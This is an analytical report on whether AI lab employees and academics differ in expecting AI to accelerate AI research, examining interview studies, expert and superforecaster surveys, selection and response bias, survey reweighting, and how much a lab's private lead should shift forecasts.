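If academics stay quiet about automated research for fear of ridicule, an anonymous survey should find more believers among them than their public statements suggest. Anonymity won't help if most of them have simply not thought about the subject, because they have no opinion to hide. Academics were still more sceptical in interviews that offered anonymity by default, so fear of being quoted can't easily explain the whole gap.

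### Earlier interviews

Two smaller interview studies, both from before the current generation of AI agents, found wide disagreement but did not break it down by employer. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from industry, non-profits and universities for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions within five years, which might automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and one participant called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between.

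All eight expected that any acceleration over those five years would come from automating engineering tasks such as coding and debugging, and they disagreed mainly about when AI would be able to do them. By 2026 the dispute had largely shifted to whether AI that writes most of the code also makes research much faster.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that Jared Leibowich and colleagues held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined a company in which 30 AI copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much intellectual labour. The supply of computing power for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate. The interviewees then estimated how long a given amount of normal progress would take. Dividing the normal time by their answers gives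 these speed-ups:

| Researcher | Over 3 years of normal progress | Over 10 years | Over another period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 2–2.5 times | 3 times (30 years) |
| 2 | – | – | 3.3 times (5 years) |
| 3 | – | – | 20 times (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5–3.3 times | – |
| 5 | 3 times | 5–10 times | – |

Five interviewees, all of whom had worked for leading AI companies, estimated the speed-up from a 900-fold increase in labour at anywhere from 1.5 to 20 times. Most named the time and computing power needed for experiments as the main constraint. Researcher 4 expected quick gains that would then fade, whereas researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow. Sceptics and believers in an intelligence explosion disagree in much the same way. Forethought notes that the interviewees came from the interviewers' own networks and probably best represent researchers who expect fairly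 quick progress. Even in this selected group, knowing that someone had worked at a lab would have helped little in predicting their estimate.

### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight people experienced in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. The study defined progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines better algorithms with more computing power. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration means that effective compute grows by the same factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

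The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then considered hypothetical evidence about what AI might be able to do by 2027. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. This narrowed the gap from 12 points to 2.5, and METR concluded that such evidence would resolve most of the disagreement.

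The superforecasters' median odds of a threefold acceleration rose by a factor of about 2.5, while the experts' hardly changed. The experts may have already expected AI to manage such projects, so success would not surprise them much, or they may have thought something else would hold progress back. The result shows that a superforecaster with a low estimate can be waiting for evidence rather than rejecting the mechanism.

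The two groups did not agree on everything. When told that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The groups also disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

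This comparison is between AI specialists and generalists and can't show what lab employees think. Of the eight experts, one had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had research experience in machine learning. With so few people, one or two changed answers could move a median considerably.

The fourth round of the LEAP panel was much larger, and its questions covered conditions for acceleration and possible signs of it, such as coding ability, hiring and investment in data centres. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the answers, collected between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86, a difference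 too small to distinguish from chance. Respondents also forecast when at least three companies with no more than five employees would each reach a value of $10 billion. The median date was 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

Where the experts and superforecasters differed, the experts usually predicted more progress, as in earlier rounds. But the errors they shared could be larger than the gap between them. On a set of hard programming problems, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, a result the median expert had expected to take five years. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of fifteen, only two more than earlier models had solved between them, so the jump in ability was less dramatic than it looks in percentages. The published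 results do not separate lab employees from other experts, so it is unclear whether lab employees made the same mistake.

### One company's figures and several readings

By September 2026, the debate included a more concrete claim, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D. The figure comes from an index that uses an Epoch AI scale running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated its work from Slack messages and other internal documents, and that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of it but was fully autonomous on none. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*,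 Anthropic acknowledged that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

The company was not claiming that its progress had accelerated by anything like the rise in the index. Its public risk report in August had put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. The share of work that Claude led had meanwhile grown at least 26-fold in six months. How can both be true? The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives part of the answer: Claude produced so much code that human review became the constraint. Anthropic described this as an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how the slow parts of a process limit the whole. If $w_i$ is the share of working time that used to go to one kind of task and $s_i$ is how many times faster that task has become, then

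$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i/s_i}$$

The example below uses invented speeds to show what the index leaves open. It assumes that the index's percentages are shares of working time, with 26% led by Claude, 64% done in collaboration and 10% done without much help.

| Speed of work Claude leads | Speed of collaborative work | Speed of the rest | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
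| Instant | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.35 times |
| 3 times faster | 1.3 times faster | Unchanged | 1.5 times |
| 5 times faster | 2 times faster | Unchanged | 2.1 times |

The same index figure is consistent with both a modest speed-up and a doubling. The difference depends mostly on how much faster people do the work they share with Claude, which the index doesn't measure. The formula also assumes that the tasks stay the same. Toner and colleagues describe an alternative, the "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. AI could then lead a growing share of today's tasks for years while people remained central to research.

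Lab leaders' statements have been less restrained than these figures. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening". Sam Altman had written in 2025 of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Neither phrase gives a rate of progress, so it is hard to say what would prove either wrong. Shirin Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, presented the index as the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. That reasonably describes the direction of the effect, but the index doesn't measure its size.

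METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in late 2025, and as guessing that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that guess would mean that AI had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, with other causes supplying the rest. But METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, even though Anthropic's researchers had access to the lab's records.

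Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI. Naam is a futurist and science-fiction author who is usually optimistic about technology. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simple model shows what this could mean. Suppose that each 1% improvement in AI leads, through its help with research, to a further improvement of $r$%, which leads to another of $r^2$%, and so on. The total is then

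$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

if $r$ is less than 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit and progress runs away. A loop five to ten times too weak has an $r$ between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add only about 11–25% to the original improvement.

Naam could be right about the loop even if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled. AI tools might greatly speed up research once without each improvement leading to another equally large one. But Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress, and METR's November report contradicts that, at least for one company. He had acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

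Naam's later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses different evidence, on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that AI manages much shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest, because real research is messier than test problems with answers a computer can check. At OpenAI, he found, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. He made little or no use of Anthropic's data because the company had not released comparable detail. METR's main evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic, while Naam's main evidence against rapid automation comes from two of its competitors, so some of their disagreement may reflect real differences between the companies.

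As a group, other outsiders don't side with either of them. Noahpinion summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress costs more. They infer that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics enough for a similar sudden leap to come soon. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines after METR's report. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought such shifts were mostly in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. Employer doesn't predict these views well, and they come from a few people who chose to write about the subject.

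### Why timeline surveys could miss this gap

LEAP found little difference between people in industry and other experts on general AI progress. This doesn't contradict the interviews by Field and colleagues, because most of LEAP's industry respondents worked outside the leading companies, while the interviews compared academics with research scientists at frontier labs. If working at a lab affects anyone's view of acceleration, it should affect those scientists' views, since they use AI in their own AI research.

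Some evidence suggests that the seven lab scientists were not unusual. Field reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, later signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". This shows that the belief extends well beyond a few chief executives. It doesn't show what share of employees hold it, since people who disagreed had no reason to sign, and people with very different probability estimates could all accept the words "could be close". The statement also asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development, so some people may have signed mainly to support that request.

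The questions also differ, and answers about the path to automated research don't translate into dates. Someone who sees a clear path might still expect it to take twenty years because the necessary computing power will be slow to arrive. Another person might expect a major obstacle but think that somebody will overcome it next year.

A real disagreement about acceleration may have only a modest effect on timelines. Suppose a lab scientist and a professor agree that AGI is 20 years away at the old pace of research, but the scientist thinks AI has doubled that pace and the professor thinks AI has increased it by 30%. If neither expects further acceleration, the scientist should forecast AGI in 10 years and the professor in about 15. Individual forecasts of AGI differ by decades, so a survey with 20 lab employees could easily miss a five-year difference between the groups. The difference would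 be much larger if the scientist also expected the pace to keep doubling.

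## Who takes which job, and who answers the survey

Selection can happen when people choose where to work, and again when they choose whether to answer a survey. The evidence on job choice is old and limited. The evidence on who answers is better because FRI compared the experts who joined LEAP with those it had invited. Lab staff were much less likely than others to take part.

### Choosing an employer

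A researcher who expects human-level AI within ten years has a good reason to join a frontier lab or an AI safety organisation, while one who expects it in a century may see either job as a waste of a career. High salaries probably weaken this effect at the labs, since they give doubters a reason to join too. Safety organisations generally pay less, so researchers' timelines may have more influence on who joins them.

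Even weak sorting can open a noticeable gap. Suppose that how soon researchers expect advanced AI has a correlation of $\rho$ with how much they want to work at a lab, that both follow bell curves, and that the keenest fraction $p$ of researchers get the jobs. On their first day, the new employees' beliefs already differ from everyone else's by an average of

$$\text{gap} = \rho \times \frac{\varphi(z)}{p(1-p)}$$

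standard deviations, where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off between those who join and those who don't. If 10% join, the fraction equals 1.95. A correlation of only 0.2 then gives a gap of 0.39 standard deviations, which LEAP would usually miss among its 20 employees of leading companies.

People also choose which jobs to leave. If doubters tend to leave the labs, the remaining staff will look more convinced each year even if no one changes their mind. Field and colleagues interviewed four former lab researchers, whose views were more mixed than those of the current ones, but four people are too few to establish a pattern.

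Most published evidence on this kind of sorting predates modern language models. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, takes public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and groups them by the speaker's field. For each person, it records roughly the first year by which they seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not.

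| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

At the median, AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years between the predictions with the soonest dates in each group, and at least sixty between those with the latest dates. People made these predictions over at least 12 years, so some of the difference may come from when they made them.

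AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that timelines depend partly on knowledge and partly on unrelated things, such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter AI, and more likely still to specialise in AGI, so experts will predict earlier dates than random people would after learning the same facts.

Expertise could produce the same numbers. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* describes the pattern each explanation might produce. Under selection, the AGI researchers' dates should resemble the early part of the other researchers' dates. The planning fallacy (people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take) might shorten every waiting time by the same proportion. Expertise might narrow the range of dates. There are so few predictions that all three explanations fit. The futurists' predictions slightly favour selection,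 because they gave about the same dates as the AGI researchers and presumably knew less about the technical work, but there were only six futurists.

AI Impacts treats the gap between groups as a rough upper limit on selection bias, since the other likely causes, such as wishful thinking, would mostly widen the gap too. But it concedes that expertise could either widen or narrow the gap. If working on AGI taught people how hard it was, they must have started out even more optimistic than their predictions suggest, and selection bias would be larger than the gap.

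Summaries of expert opinion skew optimistic when optimistic groups are more likely to state their views. AGI researchers and futurists made 19 of the 41 statements, which helps explain why the overall median is nine years earlier than the median for other AI researchers. People who volunteer predictions may also be unrepresentative of experts in general. In the discussion of *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a reader compared volunteered predictions with an early survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie and found that the surveyed experts expected AI later.

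The old division between AGI researchers and the rest of the field resembles today's division between labs and universities. Researchers could test whether the same sorting happens now by following people who change jobs to learn what lab employees believed before they joined.

### Who replies

Industry staff were the hardest experts to recruit for both surveys that compare expert groups. The table shows how many people were approached and how many took part, with figures from Murphy and colleagues for LEAP and from Karger and colleagues for the survey of economic effects.

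| Survey and group | Approached | Took part | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| LEAP, economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| LEAP, computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| LEAP, industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Economic effects, policy | 594 | 27 | 4.5% |
| Economic effects, industry | 2,209 | 30 | 1.4% |
| Economic effects, all experts | 4,866 | 147 | 3.0% |

In both surveys, policy researchers were about three times as likely as industry staff to take part. The two surveys drew names from similar sources, so they aren't independent evidence of a general rule. The LEAP rows count people under the category in which FRI found them, regardless of the employer they named when they joined, and leave out people who came by other routes. The second survey's counts of industry and policy invitations include some duplicates, so the true participation rates are slightly higher.

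The survey of economic effects paid experts $100 an hour for up to ten hours, which probably tempts a think-tank researcher more than a lab scientist. The more recent *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of AI safety and ethics researchers, also had few industry researchers relative to their influence. Its organisers recruited partly through their own professional networks. FRI tried to avoid the usual problem with recruiting through networks by asking LEAP invitees to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

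FRI also tracked two affiliations that matter more here than the broad categories. The first was working at a top AI lab, one of the ten labs behind the 20 models trained with the most computing power. Staff of these labs were 18% of the people invited but 8% of first-round respondents. The second was a tie to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has put much of both into reducing risks from AI. People with such ties were 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents.

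These shares imply that people tied to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely as others to take part, and staff at top labs about 0.4 times as likely. Both figures are approximate because the respondents include people whom FRI added after its first list.

The effective-altruism tag is the closest thing in LEAP to a label for safety-funded researchers, but it covers many other people. Murphy and colleagues applied it to anyone who met at least one of these conditions:

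- they or their employer have, or once had, funding ties to effective altruism;
- they publicly endorse it, or describe themselves as affiliated with it or adjacent to it;
- their work focuses on effective altruism, AI safety, or global catastrophic or existential risks.

An economist whose institute once accepted a grant therefore gets the same tag as someone whose whole salary comes from a safety funder. The tag also covers people who endorse the movement, so it mixes funding with opinion. FRI deliberately made it broad to get an upper limit on the movement's presence. That works for checking the sample, but a difference between tagged and untagged respondents would be weak evidence about the effect of money.

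### How raking works

Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by giving some answers more weight than others. FRI used a common method called raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time. It needs only the overall share of each characteristic among the people invited, not the share of every combination, such as young European women at top labs.

In an invented sample of 100 respondents, 28 have the effective-altruism tag and 8 work at a top lab, with 4 people counted in both groups. The target shares are 14% and 18% respectively, as in LEAP's list of invitees. Each respondent starts with a weight of 1.

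1. Multiply the weight of each tagged person by 14/28, and of each untagged person by 86/72. The tagged share is now right, but the lab share has slipped to 6.8%.
2. Multiply the weight of each lab employee by 18/6.8, and of everyone else by 82/93.2. The lab share is now right, but the tagged share has risen to 15.9%.
3. Repeat both steps until neither share moves noticeably. Here that takes about two more rounds.

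| Respondents | People | Total weight after step 1 | After step 2 | At the end | Final weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged, at a top lab | 4 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Tagged, elsewhere | 24 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| Untagged, at a top lab | 4 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Untagged, elsewhere | 68 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 1.1 |

FRI reweighted its sample by raking on eight characteristics: experience, age, gender, continent, education, category of expertise, the effective-altruism tag and top-lab affiliation. In the first round, this reduced the share of respondents with the effective-altruism tag from 28% to 12% and raised the share affiliated with top labs from 8% to 16%. The overall forecasts barely changed. The median change was zero in all three rounds, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations of individual answers.

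It would be easy to conclude that tagged people must have answered like everyone else. But raking can only move an average by the change in a group's share multiplied by the gap between that group and the rest. Suppose tagged respondents put the chance of some event at 40% and others put it at 20%. The average before and after weighting is

$$0.28 \times 40 + 0.72 \times 20 = 25.6 \qquad\qquad 0.12 \times 40 + 0.88 \times 20 = 22.4$$

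One group's answer is double the other's, yet the average moves by only 3.2 points. In LEAP's first round, a quarter of the forecasts fell by 0.07 standard deviations or more after weighting. For the tag alone to lower an average by that much, the tagged group would have to answer 0.07/0.16, or about 0.44, standard deviations higher than the rest. LEAP reports medians and adjusts for eight things, so this isn't an estimate of the real gap. But it shows that a difference between groups can be worth knowing about even when it barely changes the headline figures.

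Two corrections can also partly offset each other. Suppose everyone in the invented sample of 100 who is tagged or works at a top lab answers 40%, and everyone else answers 20%. Raking gives less weight to the tagged group and more to the lab group, which moves the average from 26.4% to 25.4%. The same could have happened in LEAP, which had too many tagged respondents and too few from labs, if both groups expected faster progress than the rest.

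FRI's reweighting result therefore supports LEAP's overall medians but provides almost no evidence on whether the tagged group agrees with the others. FRI also used unweighted answers when it tested for differences between industry, academia and policy. It could settle whether the tagged group and the others agree by publishing their forecasts side by side.

AI Impacts ran a similar check on its October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Critics suspected that people worried about AI had been more likely to reply. In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers probably were, but reports a separate median for respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly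 severe outcome, the same as for the full sample. This is a much more direct check than reweighting, although it concerns risk and not timelines.

### Answers that weights cannot replace

Raking assumes that the people who reply resemble the people who don't, within each group that it adjusts for. This assumption may be badly wrong for lab staff. Some need their employer's permission to take part, and some like talking about AI more than their colleagues do. If the only staff who reply are those who have permission or like talking about AI, giving them extra weight increases their influence on the results without adding the views of those who didn't reply.

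Weighting can even make the estimate worse. In a hypothetical survey, lab staff are 18% of the people invited. On average they give some event a 30% chance, but those who reply give it 45%. Everyone else gives it 20%, whether or not they reply.

| Calculation | Share of lab staff | Their answer | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 18% | 30% | 21.8% |
| Raw replies | 8% | 45% | 22.0% |
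| Weighted replies | 18% | 45% | 24.5% |

The raw average was nearly right because the survey had too few lab staff, which happened to offset their unusual answers. Weighting corrected the shortage but not the unusual answers, so the two errors no longer offset each other.

Missing answers could equally make the labs look too cautious. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panellists skip questions on which they have insider information. This is reasonable in a survey that pays for accuracy, but it removes some of the best-informed forecasts from the questions where private evidence would matter.

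Opinions can also put people off replying. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, refused to complete the questionnaire behind *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, calling it biased and a waste of time. If many doubters do the same, surveys will overstate experts' confidence in early success. Müller and Bostrom tested this by choosing 28 non-respondents at random and pressing them by personal email. Three replied. One gave a date later than the median of their group but earlier than the mean, and the other two gave dates earlier than both. None of the three gave the late date one might expect from a non-respondent, but the other 25 did not reply, and they probably included the most hostile.

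The AI Impacts surveys suggest that the bias can run in either direction. Katja Grace, who leads them, knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll put such people at around 10% of non-respondents, a figure she considers unlikely. But researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did. More replies from them would have made the survey's forecasts earlier.

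One can measure the remaining uncertainty by calculating how far the result would move if the missing people had given the most extreme answers possible. AI Impacts did this for people who started the 2023 survey and dropped out. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried about extinction, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the question, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still a 5% chance of extinction or something similar.

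The same method gives a much less comforting answer for people who never started. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took the survey. If the other 85% all expected human-level AI later than every respondent did, the true median would be later than any date in the results, and the reverse is equally possible. A median has no useful worst-case limits when more than half the answers are missing. For an average of probabilities, if a fraction $r$ reply and their average is $m$ per cent, the true average must satisfy

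$$r\,m \;\le\; \text{true average} \;\le\; r\,m + 100(1-r)$$

In the economic-effects survey, 147 of 4,866 invited experts finished, so $r$ is about 0.03. If those 147 gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 15%, the average among everyone invited could be anything from under 1% to over 97%.

Those extremes are implausible, but much milder assumptions can also change the result. With 97% of the answers missing, any difference between respondents and non-respondents would shift the result by almost the same amount. Experts in AI industry and policy gave the rapid scenario about two points more than economists did. That gap would roughly disappear if the economists who didn't reply would have given the scenario two points more than those who did, and roughly double if they would have given it two points less.

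Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and continent. North Americans were 55% of the economists on their list but 35% of those who took part. Reweighting changed the growth forecasts little, but it had a moderate to large effect on some forecasts of how many people will work. The industry and policy groups were too small to reweight, so Karger and colleagues advise treating those groups' results as a description of the people recruited, not of their professions.

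## What lab employees know before others do

Apart from any selection effects, lab employees learn things at work that outsiders learn later or never. How much of a gap between the two groups' claims this can explain depends on how long the evidence stays private and whether it is relevant to the survey question.

### What staff can see

The most obvious private evidence is an unreleased model. Staff can try it on their own work and notice where it still fails. Outsiders may never get the same model. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that labs will keep their largest models private and use them to train cheaper ones for customers, partly because competitors could copy a public model by training on its answers.

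A company's training records can show whether a model was still improving when training stopped and how well small test runs predicted the result of the large one, whereas a published benchmark score shows only how good the finished model is. Someone who has seen several of these records can better judge whether more computing power will keep improving models.

Staff also know about failed projects, which companies rarely announce. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its AI agents had solved a famous mathematical problem about the flow of fluids. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens (small pieces of text) across all the problems they attempted, including about 130 billion for that problem. Some of the rest went into a second success. OpenAI's staff are much more likely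 than outsiders to know how many attempts failed, and without that number it's hard to judge how reliable the system is.

A company can measure how much of its own work AI does. Outsiders could not see how quickly Claude's share of Anthropic's research was rising until the company published its index.

Seeing an unreleased model mostly helps lab employees predict AI progress over the next year. Training results are probably the best private evidence about long-range timelines, since they bear on whether progress will continue, but many employees never see them.

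### How long it stays private

For the 2025 Transformer article *When AI starts writing itself*, a journalist asked researchers whether AI companies were hiding models much better than their public ones. Most thought the labs' best internal models were only one release ahead. Companies need investors to believe they are in the lead, which gives them a reason to release their best work. Ege Erdil of Mechanize said of the better models that people imagine, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Tom Davidson of Forethought thought this could change once AI did most of the research, because a lab might then gain more by keeping a model from its rivals.

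Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. Twenty gave a clear view on whether labs would release models that can speed up AI research. Of these, ten expected labs to keep the models, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend. The most common reason for keeping models private was to avoid helping competitors, followed by the shortage of computing power, which a lab can use either to serve customers or to run its own research. The need for revenue and investment was the most common reason for release.

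News reports give dates for a few recent cases. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports when OpenAI's agents found the proof about fluids. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) does the same for two results from October. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* covers a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic particles. The table also includes Anthropic's index and, for an older comparison, the six months that OpenAI reported spending on safety work and improvements before it released GPT-4.

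| What insiders had | When they had it | When outsiders got it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months before release | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Evidence behind Anthropic's index | February to August 2026 | September 2026 | A few weeks to 7 months |
| Proof about the flow of fluids | 5 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 3 days |
| Disproof of a hypothesis about the speed of algorithms | 16 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 10 days |
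| Proof of a conjecture about waves | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 | 8 days |
| Written proof about Yang–Mills theory | By 26 October 2026 | Still private on 10 November 2026 | More than 2 weeks |

The mathematical results mostly came out within days, while outsiders waited months for GPT-4 and for the early part of Anthropic's figures. These gaps are probably shorter than typical ones, because the table can only include things that outsiders eventually heard about. A lab has good reason to announce a famous proof quickly, especially if a rival may be about to announce one too, but no such reason to announce that a training method failed.

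Still, none of this evidence suggests that labs are years ahead of what they show publicly. Six months seems a fairly generous estimate of their usual lead, at least for models.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose that time horizons double every $d$ months, that the best public model has a horizon of $h$, and that some important kind of AI arrives when the horizon reaches $H$. The wait is then

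$$t = d \times \log_2 \frac{H}{h}$$

A lab employee sees a model that is $L$ months ahead, so its horizon is already $h \times 2^{L/d}$. Putting this into the formula gives

$$t_{\text{insider}} = d \times \log_2 \frac{H}{h \times 2^{L/d}} = t - L$$

With $d = 4$ and $L = 6$, the employee's model has a horizon about 2.8 times ($2^{1.5}$) as long as the public model's. That is a large difference in ability, but it moves the forecast date by only six months, no matter how distant the target is or how fast the trend is.

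One expert quoted by Murphy and colleagues took METR's results to mean that time horizons grow by a factor of four to ten each year. The table uses that range, a public model with a 16-hour horizon, and a target of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Horizon of a model six months ahead | Outsider's wait | Insider's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6 months | 2 times as long | 42 months | 36 months |
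| 8 times | 4 months | 2.8 times as long | 28 months | 22 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 3.2 times as long | 25 months | 19 months |

The growth rate comes from public data. Two outsiders who disagree about it can make forecasts 17 months apart, nearly three times the gap between an insider and an outsider who agree about it.

Lab employees' forecasting advantage may be even smaller than six months. An outsider who knows that labs are usually half a year ahead can subtract that lead from their own forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI also requires a commercial system. If the time from internal use to release stays the same, an outsider can correctly date the next public model by extrapolating from earlier ones, and seeing it early gives the employee no advantage.

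A six-month lead would understandably feel longer to the person who has it. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced the first solution by a language model to a fairly well-known mathematical conjecture, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts. Exactly six months later, an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Someone six months ahead in May would have known about the second result while everyone else was discussing the first. They would have sounded far more excited than their colleagues at universities, with good reason, but if the trend was unchanged, their predicted date for AGI should still have been only six months earlier.

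If an employee and a professor agree about the trend, the employee's knowledge of a better internal model can't explain a ten-year gap between their forecasts. Ten years is 30 doublings at four months each, so the internal model would need a time horizon about a billion times as long as the public one. They must disagree about the trend. In the example with 2,000-hour tasks, a professor whose date is ten years later than the employee's would have to expect a doubling only every 20 months, or expect the trend to stall for years. The professor might also think that time horizons leave out whatever matters most.

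An employee could have private evidence about the trend, but one unreleased model is weak evidence. If the internal model had a horizon four times as long as the public one, when the trend predicted 2.8 times, that would fit a doubling time of three months instead of four, but it would also fit the old trend and one unusually good model. Even if the faster pace is real and continues, the employee should expect 2,000-hour tasks in 15 months while the outsider expects them in 28, a gap of just over a year.

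Several training runs in a row that beat the company's own predictions would be better evidence about the trend, as would a new method that removes a weakness sceptics consider permanent. METR's estimate for Anthropic is also evidence, but outsiders now have it too. If an Anthropic employee and a professor both accept that estimate and their forecasts still differ by ten years, the most likely explanation is that they had different priors.

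### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The best-documented case of forecasters reacting to inside knowledge concerns mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In January of that year Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" another, within a year or a year and a half. It turned out to be the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe how fluids move allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

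Later in 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that Hassabis's claim was the most common reason given by forecasters with high estimates. Most forecasters with low estimates didn't mention it, and a few dismissed corporate pronouncements. One of them cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Others pointed out that AI solved fewer than 10% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark.

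Suppose a lab head is twice as likely to make Hassabis's claim when AI will solve the problem by 2040 as when it won't. A forecaster who started at 30% should then move to 46% after hearing it. To move a forecaster from 30%, where the most sceptical quarter of the panel began, to the 81% of the most confident quarter, the claim would have to be ten times as likely when AI will succeed. That ratio seems too high for a statement from someone who gains from being believed. The high forecasters probably had other reasons to expect success too, and mentioned Hassabis because he agreed with them.

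Dismissing the claim also doesn't justify a low forecast, because a statement that carries no information shouldn't change a forecast at all. The low forecasters needed other evidence. What they had was accurate, but it was mostly about how good AI was in 2025, and the forecast period allowed fifteen years for AI to improve.

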